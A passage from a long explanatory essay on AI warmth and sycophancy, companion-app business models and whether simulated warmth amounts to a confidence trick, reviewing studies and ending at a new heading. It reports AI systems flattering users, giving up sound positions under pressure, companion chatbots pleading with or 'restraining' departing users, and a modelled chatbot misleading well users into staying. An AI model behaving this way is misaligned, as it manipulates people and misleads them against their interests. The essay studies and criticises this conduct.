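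The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, and they consistently made fewer errors than the warm models. The first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had reported this check for only two models. Simply instructing a model to be warm also tended to make it less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

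To explain why a warmer style brings errors with it, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model trained on human writing may have learned to associate warmth with softening the truth. Alternatively, earlier training on raters' preferences may have already linked them, as the mole example illustrates. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

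### Is warmth the culprit?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations caused the declines, not the warmth. They rebuilt the set with more conversations, 15,870 in total, and trained three small models on several versions of it. One version had warm replies, and another kept ChatGPT's original replies.

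Training on the unaltered replies did about as much harm as the warm training. Both, for example, lowered Llama's score on the questions about common falsehoods from 0.74 to 0.65. Across the three models and the tests of common falsehoods, general knowledge and medical knowledge, the warm version did worse than the version trained on unaltered replies in four comparisons, better in four and the same in one. These figures make it hard to blame warmth for the errors.

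The two results may be compatible. Shi and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and in the earlier experiment the model of that size was the only one that lost general knowledge. The cold-style check, which Shi and colleagues don't discuss in their main text, used three larger models. They also trained on about ten times as many conversations. Perhaps small models get worse after any heavy retraining on old ChatGPT replies, while larger ones get worse mainly when the replies are warm. Nobody has yet trained the larger models on the unaltered replies, which would help settle the question.

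A second experiment by Shi and colleagues better isolates the effect of warmth. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone was direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm where the user pressed for agreement. Training on the uniformly warm version did little harm to factual accuracy. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states, all three models scored lower for honesty than they had before the training, and lower than with the varied tone. Llama's honesty score fell from 0.50 to 0.27 with uniform warmth and to 0.42 with the varied tone.

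Their results on emotion also differ from the earlier ones. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions, the models generally became slightly less sycophantic, though most got worse at medical reasoning. One model sometimes referred an upset user to a crisis line without answering the medical question. The harm from emotional messages may therefore depend a good deal on the model and the test.

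### What agreement does to people

Many people now ask chatbots about personal matters such as a quarrel with a sister, where agreement is harder to check than a factual answer. Researchers call it social sycophancy when a system affirms the user's actions or self-image, whether or not it endorses a false statement.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where voters had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

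They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot made them rate themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

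Participants also had more trust in the competence and integrity of the sycophantic systems, and were about 13% more inclined to use them again. Some described them as "objective" or "honest".

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, giving some people a warm, humanlike reply and others a neutral, machinelike one. This had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A machinelike reply that took their side misled them about as much as a warm one. This suggests that the harm from training for warmth comes from the agreement it can bring rather than from the friendly words, and that making a chatbot brusquer without making it less agreeable would do little to reduce that harm.

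The size of these effects is harder to judge, because the comparison was with replies that disapproved of what the participant had done. The criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people more contrite, though most voters thought contrition was appropriate in the imagined conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral version that offered several perspectives and took no side. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

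Their main experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI system every other day. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood by it than people with the neutral version did, and increasingly so, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they didn't spend less time with other people and were no more certain of their views. These differences are small, but three weeks is a short period.

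In another of their studies, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. If a developer trained a model on these choices, the training would mostly reward sycophancy.

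A system can also mislead people without stating anything false, by agreeing with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers someone who asks for examples to test an idea and receives only examples that fit it. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that her new employee is lazy. If he is, she expects every incident she hears about to look like laziness; if he isn't, she expects only half to. She then hears about five incidents that all look like laziness. If she assumes that nobody selected them, Bayes' theorem doubles her odds each time, and she ends up about 97% sure. Her reasoning is sound and every incident really happened, but an assistant that picked incidents to match her suspicion would have given her the same five whether or not he was lazy. In the paper's experiment, people tried to guess the rule behind some numbers. The 105 who used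 an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average. People who received randomly chosen examples saw some that fitted the true rule but not their guess.

### Sycophancy in current models

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were current in September 2026, using 500 invented situations. In each, a simulated user sent five messages and adapted to the replies, often by pressing for a particular answer. One such user was anxious about a performance review and wanted help justifying manipulated data.

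They scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and for how well the model acknowledged the user's stated feelings and circumstances. The separation matters because some earlier tests counted any sympathy as a failure. Suppose a team leader is furious that a colleague missed a deadline and wants to write that he missed it on purpose. A good reply can acknowledge her frustration and still tell her that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent.

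With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations. The most common failure was giving up a sound position because the user insisted, without any new evidence. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. But Pulipaka and colleagues selected situations that were likely to cause sycophancy, so these percentages don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use.

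They then tried two other sets of instructions. One told the model to put accuracy first. The other, which they tested on four models, asked for the same firmness and proportionate warmth. The table shows the results for two of the models. Replies counted as "cold" if they ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: cold |
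|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

Telling a model to be accurate made it much less sycophantic but often cold. Asking for both accuracy and warmth removed more than half of the sycophancy in these two models and kept the warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so the same words may not work elsewhere. But the result shows that a model can be both kind and honest. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on replies like those of skilled doctors and therapists, who manage to be both.

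Some sycophancy still remained, as it did after the varied-tone training that Shi and colleagues tried. That training raised the rate at which Llama resisted agreeing with users on one test from 3.7% to only 9.6%.

### Flattery without a flatterer

Imagine a clothes shop whose manager keeps only the assistants whom customers rate highly. After ten years, nearly all the assistants tell customers that everything suits them. They may sincerely love all the clothes, and the manager may only have wanted staff whom customers like, but a customer would still be foolish to buy a coat on their word.

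Sycophancy in AI could arise in much the same way. Many models do badly when researchers change only what the user seems to believe, as with the question about the capital of France. When the truth is unwelcome, these models tell the user what she seems to want to hear rather than what would be good for her.

That is a failure to track the user's good, and it is enough to make trust in the system badly grounded on such questions, but it isn't evidence of a plan. Madoff knew there was no investment and chose his words to get the money. A model that agrees about London might have some goal that agreement serves, but training could equally have strengthened a habit of agreeing, and both would produce the same error rates. Getting the answer right on other occasions doesn't show that the model has such a goal, since people who know the right answer also give in to pressure without scheming. Whether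 unplanned flattery can still count as deception is a separate question.

Plans are easier to find among the people who train and sell the models. OpenAI apparently didn't intend to make its model sycophantic, and it withdrew the update within days even though the users who tested it had liked it. That suggests it gave some weight to users' welfare, or at least to its own reputation. But since OpenAI published its account in May 2025, other providers have had access to a description of what can happen when training gives too much weight to approval. A provider that now makes the same mistake had reason to expect a sycophantic model, even if it didn't want one.

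## Companion apps and the business of keeping users talking

OpenAI withdrew a flattering model even though the people who tried it had liked it. The maker of a companion app has more to lose by doing that, because it sells pleasant company. Luka, for example, markets its app Replika as "the AI companion who cares". In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) call the central conflict in this business the engagement–wellbeing paradox. Customers come to an app because they are lonely, and the company can earn more if they stay lonely. How strong the conflict is depends partly on how the app makes money.

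### What an extra hour is worth

According to Muldoon and Parke, most companion apps are free to start and earn most of their income from subscriptions. A subscriber pays the same each month whether she talks for ten minutes or a hundred hours, but the computing for each extra hour costs the provider money. A subscriber who rarely opens the app is therefore the most profitable in the short run, but she will probably cancel sooner or later. This gives the provider a reason to make her attached enough to renew, and it loses her fee if she makes friends at work and stops needing the app.

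With in-app purchases, companies profit more from moments of strong feeling than from long use. They sell extras such as romantic or sexual content, and Muldoon and Parke report that some users received voice messages they had to pay to hear, with a note saying that sending one felt "a bit intimate". *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) describes Claire Boine's test of Replika in friendship mode. Within three minutes of her downloading the app, and after only sixteen messages, it offered her a selfie. It then showed her a blurred, suggestive picture and invited her to pay for a subscription to see it clearly. A user who had grown fond of the chatbot over several months might find such an offer harder to refuse.

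Advertising ties a companion app's revenue most closely to time spent talking, because a longer conversation leaves room for more adverts. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular apps, three of which carried adverts. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three US cents per hour of use through subscriptions, and that advertising like that on social media could raise this to about fifteen. Someone who talks for an hour a day would then bring in about $4.50 a month, up from 90 cents.

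This would change the provider's incentives more than one would expect from the amounts. The three cents are an average, and a subscriber who stays up talking for another hour tonight adds nothing to the provider's income. With adverts, that hour would earn money.

### Who talks to them

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Of those surveyed, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. People can treat an ordinary chatbot as a companion, so the 33% isn't the share who use companion apps.

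Young people in the survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one used AI as a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship.

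In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship medium than high or low. But almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

### Saying goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, although they could close the window instead. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for sixty expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, an AI companion for wellbeing. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. A farewell is commercially useful because it lets the app detect that a user is about to leave and respond before she does.

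To find out how companion apps respond to farewells, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each of six apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish). The farewells came from GPT-4o rather than from people, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

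Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something she'll miss if she goes, often called FOMO (fear of missing out)
- implying that her leaving will hurt the chatbot, which they call emotional neglect
- pressing her with questions to get an answer
- carrying on as if she hadn't said goodbye
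- describing physical restraint, or telling her that she may not go

PolyBuzz's characters used at least one of these tactics in 59% of their replies and Talkie's in 57%. The rate was 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish never used any. De Freitas and colleagues report an overall rate of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies), which excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the rate to 31%. Some accounts of the research have quoted 43%, which matches neither overall rate.

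Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to pursue a public good as well as profit, and at the time it sold no premium extras. One app can't establish that the business model explains the difference, and the other five show no clear pattern either. The three with adverts included the two with the highest rates and Chai, which had the lowest.

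The audit also can't show who chose these replies. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters shown on the screen. A character written as a jealous vampire may block the door because his fans like that behavior. This excuse is less convincing for Replika, which offers each user a single companion and markets it as caring.

### What the replies did to people

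De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on those in the apps. Participants could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative messages, or a neutral one, in a conversation on an imaginary app. They rated how likely they were to stop using the app, among other things. The table combines these results with how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit. Some of those replies used more than one tactic, and the experiments left out the rarest tactic, which was to ignore the user's goodbye.

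| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages people sent afterwards | Seconds they stayed | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
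| "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

Every tactic kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The offer of "one more thing" worked best by far, though most of us would also ask a human acquaintance what the one more thing was. De Freitas and colleagues describe its effect as a rise of up to fourteen times, but the average message counts in the table give a ratio of nearly sixteen. The ratio is so large mainly because hardly anybody answers an ordinary goodbye. In absolute terms, people sent between three and four more messages and stayed for about 80 more seconds.

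But in another experiment, with 1,160 people, the tactic worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Participants in the first experiment also rated how they had felt when Jessie answered their farewell. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra activity. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear the "one more thing". Expecting to enjoy the conversation did not explain why they stayed. Anger was associated with more messages and more words but not with more time, probably because people stopped to tell Jessie off and then left. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between replies, because people rated their feelings after the conversation and the researchers couldn't assign feelings at random.

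De Freitas (2026), in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reported that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they suspect that the chatbot is manipulating them.

### Relying on the user's kindness

If a companion app's message "I need you" works, it's because the user doesn't want to hurt anyone. A provider that knowingly used such a message would be relying on the user's goodwill without trusting her, as Holton's confidence trickster does.

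Guilt didn't explain any of the extra activity in the experiment, but good manners seem to have mattered. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, including 54% of those whom Jessie had begged to stay. One person reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Another, when threatened with restraint, offered to come back after eight in the evening.

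The participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their AI companion. Guilt might be a much stronger motive for users in such relationships, but the experiments don't test this.

People who read a plea were also much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it, and that its maker deserved to be sued. The message about restraint had similar effects. The offer of one more thing did no significant damage on any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Since few people complain about the offer, which works, regulators and reporters may hear most about the tactics that help the provider least.

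The 26 seconds that Jessie gained by pleading would be worth about a tenth of a cent at the fifteen cents an hour Ark Invest hoped for. No sensible company would risk losing a subscriber for that. Yet the apps used pleas more often than the hook that kept people longest and didn't put them off, so I doubt the providers chose the replies by testing them one at a time. The replies may have come from characters that users wrote, from romantic fiction in the training data, or from training that rewarded long conversations in general. None of these origins would excuse a provider that saw the replies and left them in place.

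### A chatbot that earns by being needed

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how far a chatbot could mislead people if its developer cared only about engagement. Each user in the model either needs emotional support or is well. The chatbot has this information, but the user knows only the probability of needing support, *p*. During training, the developer fixes how often the chatbot will tell each kind of user that they need support. Users know this rule and decide whether to keep talking after they hear the chatbot's message.

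A user gains 1 − *x* if she needs support and keeps talking, *x* if she is well and leaves, and nothing otherwise, so she should keep talking only if the probability that she needs support is at least *x*. The developer gains 1 whenever a user keeps talking, whether or not she needs support.

Suppose there are 100 users, with *p* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.5. Thirty need support, seventy are well, and each right choice is worth half a point. If the chatbot gave no advice, all the users would put their own chance of needing support at 30% and leave.

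The developer does best by having the chatbot tell all thirty people in need that they need support, and then tell as many of the others as it can without losing credibility. Users will act on the message as long as at least half of those who hear it really are in need. The chatbot can therefore mislead thirty of the seventy who are well, or 43%. In general, the share of well users whom it can mislead is

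*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)/*x*

Sixty people now keep talking, though only half of them need to. The true messages make the false ones believable, much as Madoff's payments to early investors helped him find new investors.

| What the chatbot does | Users who keep talking | Users who choose rightly | Average payoff to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 0 | 70 | 0.35 |
| Misleads as many as it can | 60 | 70 | 0.35 |
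| Tells everyone the truth | 30 | 100 | 0.50 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception raises engagement without making users worse off. That is true only in comparison with silence. They treat a truthful chatbot as if it were silent, but a truthful chatbot would let all 100 people make the right choice. The deception leaves the average user 0.15 worse off than honest advice would, which is the most that the chatbot's knowledge could have been worth to her. The average also masks unequal effects. Compared with silence, 30 people in need are better off, while 30 others lose just as much by staying when they were fine.

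Scepticism helps in this model. If users kept talking only when they were at least 75% sure they needed support, the chatbot could mislead just ten of the seventy.

But real users don't know the rule. If they believed whatever the chatbot told them, it could tell all 100 that they needed support, and their average payoff would fall to 0.15, well below what they'd get if it said nothing. People who already think they probably need support are also at a disadvantage, because they keep talking anyway and the developer gains nothing by having the chatbot tell the healthy ones that they could stop.

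The model doesn't show that any company does this, and no chatbot can read a user's emotional state perfectly. But it identifies a conflict that is harder to notice than a plea at the end of a conversation. A user can see that a chatbot is begging her to stay, but if it gently tells her that she still seems fragile, she may not be able to know whether it would have said the same if she were well.

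### Relief from loneliness

Many users feel better for having a companion. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Synthetic companions, real risks* describes studies in which users reported less loneliness and got useful practice for everyday difficulties. It describes the evidence as strongest for short, structured and temporary support. De Freitas, whose farewell experiments reflect badly on the industry, also led research showing that companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard.

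In one such study, participants talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers fixed the length of each session, so the companion could not prolong the conversations. The result is good evidence that talking to a machine can help a lonely person, but weaker evidence about apps whose makers lose money when users no longer need them.

Feeling better right away may also be a poor guide to how people will feel in the longer run. In Gallup's survey, six in ten young people said they often or always scrolled through online content when lonely, and they rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. Yet people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. A companion app could similarly be pleasant on a bad night without making the user any less lonely over the next month. Consistent with this, sycophantic AI left people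 slightly less satisfied with their real social lives in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Muldoon and Parke go further, arguing that a companion can't meet lonely people's real needs, partly because it has no needs of its own and so gives them nobody to look after. This seems right about friendship, but it is less clearly an objection to using a companion for things it can do, such as rehearsing a difficult phone call. Their more worrying claim is that some users stop practising the skills human relationships require because the app is so much easier. Gallup's figures can't show whether AI companions add to young people's friendships or replace them.

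Users have mixed feelings about AI companions. In a survey published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), many users said their companions gave them comfort, confidence and good advice, and a meaningful number said they would feel a personal loss if the AI disappeared. But more than a third thought it agreed with them too much, and most expected AI to deepen loneliness in the years ahead.

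The benefits and the business model are therefore compatible up to a point, since a subscriber who feels better after each conversation has a good reason to renew. They conflict once she has had enough help, because the provider earns most if she never stops subscribing, even though the best evidence is for temporary support.

### Covert persuasion and advertising

A companion that people talk to every day might also change their opinions without their noticing. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that chatbots from leading developers were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. This doesn't show how well a companion could persuade people covertly. A companion that pursued a hidden aim only now and then in ordinary conversation might be much less persuasive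 than an open argument, though people would also be less on their guard against it.

A provider might want something easier to achieve than a change of political opinion. Few people have a settled opinion about which mattress to buy, as they often do about economic policy, so a single suggestion at the right time might be enough to sway them. A provider can also profit just by keeping people talking, which Jessie did without persuading them of anything.

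Figueroa argues that the law should forbid undisclosed advertising inside conversations with AI companions. People talk to a companion to feel understood, and they are less guarded than they would be with a salesman. An advert in the companion's usual voice takes advantage of this. It can also be targeted unusually well, because a user may have told her companion that she is sleeping badly, while a shop would have to guess it from her browsing. Figueroa accepts that the harm to any one person will often look trivial, and is more concerned about the effect of advertising across millions of intimate conversations.

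Much of this is still a forecast. Figueroa's main example, the blurred selfie, promoted Replika's own subscription. Muldoon and Parke expect product recommendations in the form of personal advice, and they note that Character.AI didn't rule out advertising when seeking $150 million from investors in 2023. The worry is still reasonable. A friend who secretly earns a commission from a restaurant may be right that the food is good, but you would want to know about the commission before booking.

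### Character.AI in court

In October 2024, the mother of a Florida teenager who had killed himself sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. She alleged that one of its chatbots had encouraged him to harm himself. As Figueroa notes, the parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, before any final ruling on whether the company was responsible for his death.

By October 2026 Character.AI was in bankruptcy proceedings. On 14 October a bipartisan coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court and asked it to protect children and consumers in any sale of the company's business or assets (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They allege that the company's chatbots posed as adults and licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent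 conduct, and encouraged children to take illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents.

Users have a particular reason to worry about a sale. Some of the characters presented themselves as therapists or doctors, and the attorney general's office says the company collected sensitive information through the chats. Someone who confided in one of these characters may have trusted the company that ran it, but had no chance to decide whether to trust the buyer.

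Even without a sale, users have little control over what happens to a companion. When Luka briefly removed erotic role-play from Replika in early 2023, some users were so distressed that Reddit moderators posted suicide prevention information. Luka remained in business and could reverse its decision, but if a provider goes bankrupt, its promises to users may be worth little unless the court or the buyer upholds them.

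## Is simulated warmth a confidence trick?

Someone who told her troubles to a chatbot posing as a therapist, and later learned how its maker earned money, might say that she had fallen for a con. Set out as an argument, the charge against warm AI systems goes like this:

1. The system's manner gives the user the impression that it has goodwill toward her.
2. No such goodwill guides what it does.
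3. Someone gains from her having that impression.
4. The impression misleads her, to her cost.
5. So she stands to the system, or to its provider, as a victim stands to a confidence trickster.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose a café owner keeps a parrot that says "I love you" to everyone. A lonely customer comes to believe that the bird is fond of her, visits every day and spends more than she can afford. All four premises are true. But if the owner just likes parrots and has no idea why she keeps coming, he hasn't conned her. He would be much closer to a trickster if he had realized why and moved the cage next to her table. The argument also needs the premise that someone creates the impression, or keeps it going, because of what they gain from it.

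The parrot may still have deceived her. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it to, because what matters is the false belief it produces. That seems right about deception, but a confidence trick also requires someone who intends to deceive.

### Giving an impression of goodwill

Companion apps give an impression of goodwill, since their makers advertise it. Character.AI, for example, has promised chatbots that "hear you, understand you, and remember you", a slogan quoted in Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*. Other technology companies now sell "care platforms" and "wellbeing assistants", according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*.

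The premise is less obvious for ordinary assistants. Gleick quotes the psychologist Sherry Turkle as saying, "Whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception." This is too strict, because a program that says "I couldn't find that file" misleads hardly anyone about its feelings. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) distinguishes several levels of humanlike design. Some systems act humanlike but remind people that they are machines. Others say things like "I believe in you!" and don't correct anyone who takes this literally. At the highest level, a system claims emotions or a lasting self, as in "I will miss you if you die". Babel and colleagues would allow that only in rare cases, such as trying to prevent a suicide.

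Their levels measure how far a system claims to be like a person, which isn't the same as claiming to be kind. But they help show where the first premise is true. A companion that says it missed you gives an impression of goodwill. An assistant that says "Happy to help!" may give no stronger an impression of goodwill than a cashier who says "Have a nice day".

### Can a language model care?

In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, the philosopher Grace Helton (2026) argues that language models can't care about anyone. Helton starts from the idea that friends must care about each other for the other's own sake, and that this care must dispose each of them to look after the other. Helton thinks that neither side of a relationship between a person and a language model meets these conditions.

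Helton thinks a person can't care for a language model for its own sake, because it has no interests of its own. The same is true of a swimming pool. Its condition matters only because people want to swim, so even someone who looks after it with great devotion isn't doing so for the pool's sake. Helton accepts that a model can *provide* care, since its reassuring words may really comfort someone, but thinks it can't care *about* that person, because it has no consciousness, emotions or deep values.

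Only the model's side bears directly on the second premise. A swindler's victim wants to know whether he cared about her, and it hardly matters whether she could have done him any good. Lott and Hasselberger (2025) base their case in *With Friends Like These* on the person's side, partly because defenders of friendship with machines already have a reply about the model's side. The roboticist Kate Darling compares such relationships to those with pets, and points out that we can care for something that doesn't care back. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker describes "e-friendship" as one-way affection. These replies may show that a user's love for her chatbot is real, but they give her no reason to think anything is looking after her.

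A reader of Helton's post asked what justifies the assumption that models have no desires. Another answered that we can explain a model's behaviour by the functions it has learned to optimise, so there is no need to add desires. Helton agreed, adding that the human visual system also learns and makes complicated predictions, yet nobody thinks it wants anything. The comparison shows that complex learning isn't enough for desire. The second reader's appeal to simplicity is weaker, since we could in principle explain a person's behaviour by the firing of neurons without showing that the person had no desires. Helton also suspects that desires require feelings and sensory experience. If so, current models have no desires, but many people who doubt that conclusion would also doubt the premise.

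Helton's argument makes it harder to call the model itself a swindler. A swindler wants his victim's money. If a model has no interests, it doesn't care about the person it is talking to, but it doesn't want her money either.

### Good service without feeling

One reply to the second premise is that a system may serve people reliably whatever it feels. The philosopher John Danaher defends a version of this called ethical behaviourism. In *Robot Betrayal*, he points out that his partner can't look inside his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to go by what he does. He thinks we should judge robots in the same way, so if a robot behaves in every respect as though it cares about you, you are entitled to treat its care as genuine.

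This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher leaves open what feelings ultimately are. The robot also has to meet a high standard. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but you could check whether its gaze follows you and whether it can describe your clothes. Likewise, a robot that is sometimes affectionate and sometimes acts against your interests may be a false friend. Danaher takes the inconsistency, rather than the lack of some inner state, as the sign of this.

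Islam (2026), in *The Illusion of Friendship*, finds a similar idea in Confucian ethics, in which people recognize goodwill by consistent conduct because they cannot inspect each other's intentions. Islam thinks this explains why users see chatbots as friends, but denies that chatbots are friends, because they have no intentions and nobody can hold them accountable.

Danaher is right that people judge each other by behaviour, but Bernie Madoff's clients judged him that way too. Ethical behaviourism may be a good theory of what they could reasonably believe, but not of whether he was conning them.

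A chatbot's warm words are also weak evidence that it cares, since its training would explain them either way. The same training would not explain nearly as well why a system kept serving the user's good when that conflicted with other interests.

The second premise is therefore probably true if goodwill requires feeling, but that isn't enough to support the charge. A hospital app might remind an elderly man in a gentle voice to take his pills, and tell him to call a doctor whenever his symptoms worry him. The hospital pays for any extra appointments and wants him to have them. The app may feel nothing, but like a kind note left on the fridge, it can convey the goodwill of the people responsible for the message. The man isn't wrong to think that someone is looking after him.

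### Whose trick would it be?

In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano loves Roxane but writes love letters to her on behalf of the handsome Christian, and the letters make her fall in love with Christian. Danaher uses the story to ask whose motives a robot's signals really serve. For a chatbot, these could be the motives of the model, the character it plays or the provider.

The model doesn't get the subscription fee. Its training rewarded it only with scores, and it needn't receive any further reward for flattering someone after its release. It may resemble an orchid that looks like a female bee. Male bees try to mate with the flower and carry off its pollen. The orchid deceives them, but only because its ancestors left more offspring when they looked more like bees. But Danaher allows that a sophisticated robot might learn deceptive goals of its own. A model with such goals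 could be a trickster in its own right, even if those goals didn't involve money.

The character is even less likely to be the trickster. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) describes Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo. She chose his personality, and the system added details, including two other lovers. In their story Leo loves Ayrin, just as Mr Darcy loves Elizabeth Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, so in a sense the character has goodwill toward her. But he can't spend her money, or help her outside the story except through the words the model generates.

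The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the real danger is the provider. In the talk *AI and Trust*, Schneier contrasts asking a friend to deliver a package, which relies on the friend's character, with paying the post office to do it, which relies on its systems. Companies profit when customers confuse the two kinds of trust, and Schneier expects a chatbot's conversational manner to make the confusion worse. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, you won't know whether that's because the hotel is good value or because it paid the AI company. Schneier calls services like this "double agents", because they appear to work for the user while secretly working for their owners.

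Schneier is right about the incentive, but a company can profit from friendliness without tricking anyone. Airlines profit from a flight attendant's smile, and most passengers know that. If users would keep paying after learning exactly why the chatbot talks as it does, the provider's income doesn't depend on their confusing a service with a friend.

The information scientist Jacob Erickson calls the user's side of this problem the "fake friend dilemma". *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) introduced the term in a discussion of advertising in chatbots. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) defines it as a condition in which users trust AI agents that seem supportive but pursue goals that conflict with the users' own. The harms include covert advertising, political propaganda, nudging people's behaviour and surveillance. This definition covers more than confidence tricks,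 because it doesn't require anyone to have chosen the goals dishonestly. A charity's chatbot that accidentally learned to flatter people could be a fake friend. In Schneier's hotel example, by contrast, somebody knows about the payment and hides it.

### Warmth as a cover

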